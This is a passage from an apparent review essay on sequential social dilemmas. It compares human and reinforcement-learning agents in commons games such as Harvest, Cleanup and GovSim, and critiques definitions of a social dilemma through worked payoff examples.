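A similar problem affects the finding that fines weaken agreements. Groups that could talk and fine each other earned less once they could do neither, while groups that could only talk did not earn less once they had to stop. The decline appeared in groups that had used the fines. Janssen, Holahan and colleagues conclude that punishing people erodes cooperation. However, groups probably used fines because some members were already breaking the agreement, and those groups might have done worse later anyway.

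In the 2017 version of Harvest, a player who fires the time-out beam loses only time. The beam protects apples even if the target learns nothing from it, because a removed player can't pick any. A fine, by contrast, protects tokens only if somebody responds by harvesting less.

### Dividing up the screen

When people could talk face to face, they often divided the resource by area. Janssen and Ostrom (2008), in *TURFS in the lab*, gave groups three rounds in which anyone could harvest anywhere. Groups quickly harvested everything on the screen in every round when they couldn't talk, but agreed to split up the space and harvest more slowly when they could.

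Some participants had been in an earlier experiment that used private property to control harvesting. They were better at making rules but tended to copy the property system they knew. Newcomers needed one more round to manage the resource equally well, and they invented a wider variety of rules.

*Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons* (Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which participants could pay to replace open access with private property. Half of them did.

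An agreed border is easy to check because, as Janssen points out, anyone seen in the wrong place has broken a rule, even if nobody saw them harvest. People set their borders by agreement, whereas the only armed agent in Harvest held its territory by shooting at intruders.

Janssen's 2013 experiment tested the effect of limiting what participants could see. Twenty-three groups of five played six periods and could chat before either the first three or the last three. In some groups, participants saw the whole screen and everyone's running total. In the others, they saw only the tokens and players within six cells.

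In the first period, groups with the narrow view collected more tokens, though the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05). Janssen's explanation is that most people are conditional cooperators, who hold back as long as others do. A participant who sees the whole screen soon notices a fast harvester and speeds up too, while one with a narrow view may take much longer to notice.

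In later periods, the narrow view became a disadvantage. Chat raised the number of tokens left standing less in groups with the narrow view than in groups with a full view, and when the chat ended, the narrow-view groups let the stock fall lower. Not seeing free riders may help a group at first, but it also makes an agreement hard to monitor.

### People at the river

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, had 120 people play Cleanup in groups of five. Each group played 14 episodes of about two minutes, seven in each of two conditions:

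- **Identifiable:** every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each player had recently cleaned.
- **Anonymous:** the other four players all had the same colour, and each person saw a bar only for their own cleaning.

Half the groups started with each condition. Participants earned half a penny per point and could pay 4 points to take 40 from someone else.

McKee and colleagues first checked that the game was a social dilemma for people. They counted a person as a cooperator in an episode if the person spent at least 76 steps cleaning, a cut-off that they took from the distribution of the data. People ate the following average numbers of apples:

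| | No others cooperate | All four others cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 150 | 372 |
| **Defect** | 110 | 466 |

The table shows greed without fear, as in Chicken. Language models produced the same pattern in OpenCleanup. But people chose how much to clean, so the cells describe different groups of people, and some of the differences between cells may reflect skill.

Within a group, a person who cleaned for one step more than the group's average ate about one apple fewer. But when a group's average cleaning time was one step higher, its members ate about 3.7 more apples each.

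McKee and colleagues also trained 120 agents for each condition. An agent's reward was its points from the game plus

−α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0)

where c is how much the agent has recently cleaned and c̄ is the group's average. The values of α and β varied between agents and averaged about 2.7 and 0.18. Falling below the average therefore cost about 15 times as much as rising above it by the same amount. To imitate anonymity, the researchers let agents register other agents' cleaning only when it happened within nine squares of them.

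| | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's points per episode | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Group's steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Turn-taking score | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Territory score | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

All four measures moved in the same direction for people and agents. The changes were larger among the agents, whose total rose by 78% when they were identifiable, compared with 25% for people.

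Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, describe the same experiment again and write that anonymity "destroys" human cooperation. That is too strong, because anonymous groups still did 85% as much cleaning as identifiable ones and earned 80% as many points. By comparison, a group in which nobody reached the 76-step cut-off ate only about 550 apples.

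It is also unclear which part of the treatment mattered, because identifiable players could both recognise one another and see how much each had cleaned. People said they were more concerned about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable, with an average of 4.0 on a seven-point scale compared with 1.8 when they were not. This supports an explanation based on reputation, but seeing how much each player had cleaned could also have helped people judge what a fair share was.

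### Did people take turns?

McKee and colleagues conclude that both people and agents coordinated by taking turns rather than dividing up the river. The researchers' turn-taking score depends on how many times other players entered the river between one player's visits. It is 0 if one player makes every visit and 1 if all five rotate perfectly.

If five players visited equally often but in random order, the score would be about 0.59. The identifiable agents scored 0.75, well above this. People scored 0.62 when identifiable and 0.58 when anonymous, so their order was close to random in both conditions.

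The score also rises when more players take part. Three players visiting in random order would score only 0.40. So the small increase among people could mean that more of them helped, without taking turns. The experiment gives good evidence of turn-taking by agents but much weaker evidence of it by people.

Hughes, Zhu and colleagues suggest that taking turns is easier to learn than keeping to a territory. A player in the orchard sees a cleaner return, and apples soon become scarce unless somebody else goes to the river, so the player learns when to clean. Five players exploring at random are very unlikely to stay in five separate parts of the river long enough to discover that keeping to territories works.

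Incentives may matter as well. A player who cleans a stretch of river gets no apples from it, so dividing up the river determines who cleans where but not who gets the benefit.

### What the comparison can support

Anonymity reduced cleaning similarly in people and agents, but this is weak evidence that they cooperate for the same reasons, because the modellers largely built the effect into the agents. An agent loses reward for cleaning less than the others, and the anonymous condition hides much of what the others do, so the agents' drop in cleaning is unsurprising.

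Hughes, Zhu and colleagues argue that their model still has an advantage over earlier ones. Anonymity shouldn't affect agents that dislike inequality, for example, because they respond to how rewards are spread and not to who receives them. But the penalty in the reputation model doesn't depend on identities either, since it is calculated from only the agent's own cleaning and the group's average.

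Researchers could test this by showing people the group's average without revealing who had cleaned. If people mainly want to keep up with the average, as the formula assumes, they should clean about as much as players who can be identified. If they care about what others think of them, they should clean less. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues don't claim that reputation is the only possible explanation, and they acknowledge that their model assumes everyone already knows that cleaning is expected.

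People scored higher than the agents, but the scores are not comparable because the two groups played different versions of the game. In the people's version, apples could grow more than twice as fast, episodes had twice as many steps, and apples kept growing until pollution reached 60% of the river, compared with 32% in the agents' version.

People and agents also learned in very different ways. People were taught in tutorials that a clean river makes apples grow, then played 28,000 steps in less than half an hour. Each agent trained for 100 million steps, which would take about 69 days of nonstop play at the human pace. People also arrived with ideas about fairness and habits from other games.

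Two groups may reach similar total harvests in different ways. In the token game, people preserved more of the resource by talking and agreeing to wait. In the 2017 version of Harvest, agents recovered from their early overharvesting largely because they kept removing one another from the map.

In reply to the complaint that their agents are unlike people, Perolat and colleagues call their model reductionist and don't claim that it is more realistic than ordinary game theory. Their agents can't bargain, build consensus or reason about one another's thoughts, yet they sometimes sustain a commons. The model is therefore a test of how much agents can achieve by trial and error without those abilities. Perolat and colleagues add that nonhuman organisms also solve such problems.

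This is a good answer to the objection that the agents lack human abilities, since the point is to leave those abilities out. But it shows only that trial and error can sometimes be enough, not that people rely on it. Human groups that couldn't talk got worse with practice, while groups that could talk improved quickly.

The laboratory results don't rule out a larger role for trial and error over a longer time. The agents in Harvest also got worse at first and began to recover only after about 1,500 episodes. The silent human groups played three periods before their conditions changed. To find out whether people would eventually recover too, researchers would need silent groups that play for hundreds of periods and can temporarily remove one another instead of imposing fines.

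## Competing definitions of a sequential social dilemma

In most of these games, researchers had to decide which behaviour counts as cooperation. For people in the river game, the threshold was 76 steps of cleaning. Wolves were classified by the setting in which they had trained. In the well game, changing the criterion turned a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Such a change can even leave no dilemma at all, so some researchers have looked for definitions that don't require a criterion for cooperation.

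### One game, four classifications

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from the discussion of the fishery has payoffs of R = 3, T = 5, S = 0 and P = 1 per round and a discount factor of 0.9. If cooperating means always cooperating and defecting means always defecting, the returns are ten times the payoffs per round, so the table of returns is still a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Now suppose that cooperating means cooperating until the other player defects, and defecting forever after that. Two such players still get 30 each. A player who always defects against one of them gets 5 once and then 1 a round, for 5 + 9 = 14, while the cooperator gets 0 + 9 = 9. There is no longer any greed, because 14 is less than 30. There is still one point of fear, because a player facing a constant defector gets 10 by defecting and 9 by cooperating. These payoffs form a Stag Hunt in which cooperating carries very little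 risk, since it has the higher expected payoff if the partner has more than a 1 in 17 chance of cooperating.

The defecting policy matters too. A milder defector might defect in the first round and then copy the other player's last move. Matching it with unconditional cooperators and with tit for tat gives two more tables:

| Cooperating policy | Defecting policy | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
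| Always cooperate | Always defect | 30 | 50 | 10 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Cooperate until the other defects | Always defect | 30 | 14 | 10 | 9 | Stag Hunt |
| Always cooperate | Defect once, then copy | 30 | 32 | 10 | 27 | Chicken |
| Tit for tat | Defect once, then copy | 30 | 26.3 | 10 | 23.7 | no dilemma |

The payoffs per round and the discount factor are the same in every row. Leibo and colleagues let a policy depend only on what a player currently observes, so in the last three rows the state must record past moves. Adding that record doesn't change what the players can do or what they earn.

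The 2017 definition refers to sets of policies but doesn't specify whether one pair of policies or every pair must satisfy the inequalities. If one pair is enough, a set that contains the policies in the first row makes the game a dilemma. If every pair must satisfy them, adding the policies in the last row means the game is not a dilemma. Leibo and colleagues averaged over random pairs in their experiments, so the result depends on how common each policy is in the pool.

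This dependence is easier to defend if the aim is to describe the choices that particular players face. If everyone in a population has learned either to always cooperate or to always defect, the first row describes their incentives correctly, because they can't benefit from a conditional policy that nobody has discovered.

Measuring payoffs can also show that a supposed dilemma is not one. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du, Leibo and Luck examined Externality Mushrooms, a game for five agents. A red mushroom gives 1 point to whoever eats it, while a green one gives 2 points split among all five. Although this seems to tempt agents to eat red, eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits later when the others eat the new ones. Agents generally did better with cooperative policies, and the group's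 total was highest with one defector. Willis and colleagues concluded that the game is not a social dilemma.

Guo and colleagues found fear in the *SocialJax* version of this game. Both results may be right about the policies tested, because those policies were trained differently. Guo and colleagues trained their cooperators on a shared reward, while Willis and colleagues took theirs from agents that learned from their own rewards as the group gradually grew to five. The two versions of the game could also differ in ways that matter.

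The defence is strongest when the policies come from the population whose incentives are in question. It is weaker for Gathering and Wolfpack, where the cooperators and defectors had trained in different settings from those where they were matched.

### Comparing equilibria with the best outcome

Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, use a definition that needs no labels. They compare the best total return that the players could produce with the total in the worst Nash equilibrium:

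price of anarchy = (highest total return) / (lowest total return in any Nash equilibrium)

A Markov game is a social dilemma if this ratio is above 1. The main advantage of this definition is that researchers who disagree about what cooperation looks like should still agree on whether a game is a social dilemma.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the best total is 60. Always defecting is an equilibrium with a total of 20, so the price of anarchy, which divides the best total by that of the worst equilibrium, is 3. Cooperating until the other player defects is also an equilibrium, with a total of 60. Dividing by the total of this best equilibrium gives the price of stability, which is 1. The definition therefore requires a choice between equilibria instead of a choice between policies. A high price of anarchy means that rational players could do badly, even if they are unlikely to.

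The ratio can also exceed 1 when neither player is tempted to defect. Suppose two drivers each get 2 if both keep left, 1 if both keep right and 0 if they choose different sides. In the worst equilibrium, each driver chooses at random, keeps left a third of the time and averages 2/3, so the price of anarchy is 3. Yet if both keep left, neither driver gains by switching. For matrix games, Duque and colleagues also require that a player gain by defecting against cooperators, which excludes the Stag Hunt. Their definition for Markov games drops this condition, so a Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection counts as a social dilemma, with a ratio of 4.

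Negative totals cause another problem. Subtracting 2 points from every payoff in each round of the repeated game would leave the incentives unchanged, but the best total would be 20 and the worst equilibrium total −20. The ratio would be −1, so the game would no longer count as a dilemma. Using the difference between the totals instead of their ratio would avoid this.

Computing the price of anarchy exactly requires finding the best joint policy and the worst equilibrium, which is infeasible for most games with many states. Duque and colleagues therefore used trained agents to estimate it in InvestESG, a simulation in which companies can spend money on reducing climate risk and investors choose which companies to fund. With the default settings, the observed ratio was close to 1, and even investors that effectively cared only about companies' environmental and social scores hardly changed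 the outcome. When the researchers made climate spending 70 times as effective, such investors did change the outcome, and the price of anarchy rose.

Whether spending on the climate poses a dilemma depends on how effective it is. Suppose there are five companies, and each dollar that one of them spends saves every company the same amount. If that amount is below 20 cents, the group loses money. If it is between 20 cents and a dollar, the group gains but the company that spends the dollar loses. If it is above a dollar, that company gains too, so there is no dilemma.

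Duque and colleagues prove that InvestESG has a similar middle range, but only in a simplified version where investors never move their money, each investor funds a single company, and no company has spent anything on the climate before. They found the factor of 70 for the full simulation by experiment.

Both parts of an observed ratio can be wrong. The agents may not be at an equilibrium, since *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* reports that agents who learn separately have no general guarantee of reaching one. The researchers may also have missed the best outcome. In the modified InvestESG, agents trained on everyone's summed rewards failed to find the best policies once there were more than two companies and two investors, even though they shared a goal. Because underestimating the best outcome lowers the ratio, a ratio near 1 could mean either that there is no dilemma or that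 there is one and the researchers haven't found the better outcome.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* defines social dilemmas without reference to equilibria, as games in which independently optimised policies fail to maximise collective welfare. This definition is much easier to test, but it can make poor learning look like a conflict of interest. In Externality Mushrooms, agents that trained in a full group from the start ate almost nothing but red mushrooms. This counts as a dilemma under the definition, even though each agent would have gained by switching and had only failed to learn to do so.

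### How much sharing would solve the problem

Willis and colleagues ask how much reward players must share before selfish play serves the group. Each of n players keeps a share s of its own return and divides the rest equally among the others, so that player i ends up with

Rᵢ′ = s × Rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the other players' returns)

The self-interest level, s*, is the largest share of their own rewards that players can keep while still preferring to cooperate. It can't fall below 1/n, where each of the n players gets an equal part of the total. A low value indicates a severe conflict of interest, so s* measures how severe a social dilemma is as well as whether a game is one. To reduce overfishing, Willis and colleagues propose that fishing nations could exchange part of their profits.

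In the first version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player whose partner always cooperates gets 30 by cooperating and 50s by defecting, so it prefers to cooperate when s is below 0.6. If the partner always defects, the threshold for cooperating is 0.8. The self-interest level is the lower of the two, 0.6. With the policy that cooperates until the other player defects, this level rises to 0.8. The measure therefore depends on the chosen policies when applied to a payoff table, as the 2017 definition does.

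For larger games, Willis and colleagues let agents learn the policies. They first trained agents on their own rewards in groups that grew from one player to the full number. Starting from these selfish policies, they then lowered s in steps and continued training at each step. Their estimate is the largest s at which the group's total reward was not significantly lower than the highest total at any s.

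With seven agents, this gave a level between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. An agent values one of its own apples about two and a half times as much as another agent's at 0.29, and twice as much at 0.25. By this measure, the conflict is slightly worse in Clean Up.

The comparison is fragile, however. Groups in Clean Up averaged 4,613 points at s = 0.25 and 4,173 at s = 0.29, and the p-value for the difference was 0.06. Willis and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.1, so they rejected the higher share. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, they would have accepted it, and the estimates for the two games would have been the same. They also ran only five seeds per game. Noisy results make a high share harder to reject, which can make a dilemma look milder than it is.

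The estimate also depends on how well the agents learn. In Harvest, seven agents that shared rewards equally collected less in total than one agent had collected alone. All seven would have done better if six had waited in an empty corner while the seventh harvested. The standard for full cooperation was therefore the result these agents achieved together, which was well short of the best possible outcome.

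The agents' earlier training also matters. Agents that had trained alone, and so had no selfish habits towards others, also learned to cooperate at a share slightly above the estimate, but more slowly. The self-interest level is better understood as the amount of sharing that reliably gets a selfish group to start cooperating than as the minimum that could support cooperation.

Willis and colleagues also use labelled policies to check whether a game is a dilemma. They require that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection, that each player sometimes gains by defecting, and that the group's total rises whenever a player switches to cooperation. The last requirement excludes the irrigation channel, where a fifth cleaner lowers the total from 44 to 42.5. The channel still satisfies the 2018 definition for groups, and each farmer is tempted to leave the cleaning to someone else.

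### Players with different payoffs

Using a single share for everyone works best when players are interchangeable, and Willis and colleagues leave unequal players to future work. The original inequalities have the same limitation because they use the same R, P, S and T for both players. As recently as February 2026, Xu and colleagues defined social dilemmas as symmetrical two-player games.

In *Fairness over Equality*, from the same month, Demir, Aydın and colleagues gave each player its own four payoffs. The first three of the original inequalities must hold for each player, and either both players must have greed or both must have fear. The dilemma is asymmetric if any of the four payoffs differs between the players.

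The condition on greed and fear leaves out some real conflicts. Suppose one player has the Chicken payoffs (R = 3, P = 0, S = 1, T = 4) and the other has the Stag Hunt payoffs (R = 4, P = 1, S = 0, T = 3). The first player has only greed and the second only fear, so the game doesn't qualify. But the first player wants to do the opposite of the second, while the second wants to match the first. In the only equilibrium, each cooperates half the time and averages 2, although mutual cooperation would give them 3 and 4. The condition would include this game if it required each player to have greed or fear, but not both players to have the same motive.

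Unequal payoffs also affect attempts to make agents fair. Demir and colleagues describe two prisoners who face the same choice, except that one has a previous conviction that adds five years to every sentence. If both cooperate, the prisoner with the conviction serves six years and the other serves one. If only the prisoner with the conviction defects, that prisoner serves five years and the other serves three.

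Defecting cuts that prisoner's sentence by one year and narrows the gap between the two sentences from five years to two. If the prisoner dislikes being behind, with a weight of α on each year of the gap, the gain from defecting rises from 1 to 1 + 3α. A reward meant to encourage fairness therefore gives the worse-off player more reason to defect.

The remedy is to compare each player's outcome with the range of outcomes possible for that player. If 0 stands for being exploited and 1 for exploiting the other, mutual cooperation scores 0.67 for both prisoners, and the gap disappears. In longer games the range isn't known in advance, so Demir and colleagues use the lowest and highest values that an agent's recent reward has reached so far. This could hide exploitation, because an agent that has never had a good outcome has a low maximum, and even a small reward can look like the best it could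 get.

### When help goes in a circle

In some groups, the players who help and the players who could repay them are different people. Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning*, describe groups in which each player can help only the next one around a circle. Their formal definition requires at least three players and four conditions:

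1. A player can't directly help the player who helps it.
2. A player gains when the previous player helps it.
3. A player loses by helping the next one.
4. In at least some cases, the help is worth more to the receiver than it costs the giver.

In their game, Collect, four agents each stay in their own room, where coins of different colours appear. A coin gives 2 points to the agent whose colour it is, whoever picks it up, but an agent that picks up another agent's coin loses 1. Suppose A can collect only B's coins, B only C's, C only D's and D only A's. If each agent picks up one coin, each gains 2 points and loses 1.

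The two-player inequalities don't identify this dilemma. A can help B, but B can't help A, so no pair of players would both gain by cooperating with each other. A Schelling diagram does show the conflict. On average, a player who doesn't help gets 2x/3 when x of the three others help, and a player who helps gets one point less, so the game looks like a Prisoner's Dilemma. But when one other player helps, nobody gets the average of 2/3. A player who doesn't help gets 2 if the helper is the one who can help them, and 0 otherwise. The diagram doesn't show whose help each player depends on.

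Ordinary tit for tat also doesn't work, because B can't return A's help. Each player must instead help the next one as long as the previous one helps it. Retaliation then takes longer to reach a player who stops helping. If A stops for good and each player copies what happened to it in the last round, A keeps receiving help for three more rounds. With these payoffs, stopping is unprofitable only if the discount factor is at least about 0.79, compared with 0.5 for two players who help each other directly.

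Le Gléau and colleagues built an agent that estimates who could help whom and who is currently doing so, then decides whom to help. It did better than selfish agents but struggled to work out the network accurately. They also suggest that their conditions, without the first, could describe ordinary two-player dilemmas. This is true only of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because they assume that helping always leaves the helper worse off, while in Chicken and the Stag Hunt cooperating is sometimes the better choice.

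### Does a harvesting simulation qualify?

Many language-model studies use GovSim, a simulation from *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) in which agents share a resource such as a lake of fish. In the version described in *Theory of Scene* (2026), the shared pool holds up to 100 units, and each round the agents privately choose how much to take. What remains then doubles, up to that limit, and the pool collapses if it falls below 5 units.

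Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added elections to GovSim and offered a proof that their version is a sequential social dilemma. They define cooperation as harvesting at a sustainable threshold. With a stock of x, a growth factor g, a capacity M and k agents, the threshold for each agent is

(gx − M)/(gk)

or zero if this is negative. With eight agents, a full pool of 100 and a growth factor of 2, it is 6.25 units. Defectors take more than the threshold on average.

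The proof asserts that the pool lasts forever if everyone cooperates and eventually collapses otherwise. It gives mutual defectors the value of threshold harvests up to the collapse. A lone defector gets slightly more than this, and an exploited cooperator slightly less. The inequalities then have the following support:

| Inequality | Support in the proof |
|---|---|
| R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S | follow if any defection leads to collapse |
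| P > S (fear) | assumed, because mutual defection is "preferable to being exploited" |
| T > R (greed) | not shown |

With these values, T is only slightly above P, so it is normally below R. Faulkner and colleagues therefore describe a Stag Hunt, which meets the 2017 definition if their assumptions hold.

But defection doesn't always lead to collapse. Suppose one of the eight agents always takes 2 units more than the threshold, and the growth factor is exactly 2. In the first round the group takes 52 units, and the remaining 48 grow back to 96. The threshold is now 5.75, so the group takes 48 and the pool returns to 96 every round. The defector gets 7.75 units per round, more than the 6.25 it would get if everyone cooperated, while the cooperators get 5.75.

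If all eight agents take 2 extra units, the pool settles at 68 and each gets 4.25. An agent adds 1.5 units to its long-run harvest by switching from cooperation to this mild defection, whatever the others do. The game is then a Prisoner's Dilemma with both greed and fear. The theorem's conclusion is right for these policies, but the proof doesn't establish it.

If a more extreme defector takes everything at once, the result depends on the length of the game. The experiments last at most six rounds, so steady cooperation with a growth factor of 2 yields 37.5 units per agent. A lone grabber gets 56.25 if the other seven get their 6.25 units first. If all eight grab, each gets 12.5, while a lone cooperator among grabbers gets at most 6.25. This is again a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a game without a fixed end, the temptation to grab disappears at discount factors above about 0.89, leaving a Stag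 Hunt. Both calculations are approximate because the growth factor in the simulation varies at random between 1 and 3.

The main result is that, across the models tested, groups with elected leaders harvested 55% more in total and survived more than twice as long as groups without leaders. How to interpret this depends on whether the game is a Stag Hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma. A leader in a Stag Hunt only has to convince the agents that the others will hold back, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma each agent still gains by taking more than the agreed amount.

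The experiment can't show whether elections overcame that temptation. The groups with elections included candidates instructed to care about the group to different degrees, while the groups without leaders had only neutral agents. Some of the restraint may therefore have come from agents that weren't trying to maximise their own harvest. A better test would give every agent the same selfish instructions, with and without elections.

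Other language-model studies keep the rules of a dilemma but remove the separate players. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, a single program controls all the agents in Cleanup or Gathering, and Gallego acknowledges that this turns the dilemma into a joint coordination problem. The games would become dilemmas again if one agent could run a program written to maximise its own return while the others kept the shared one.
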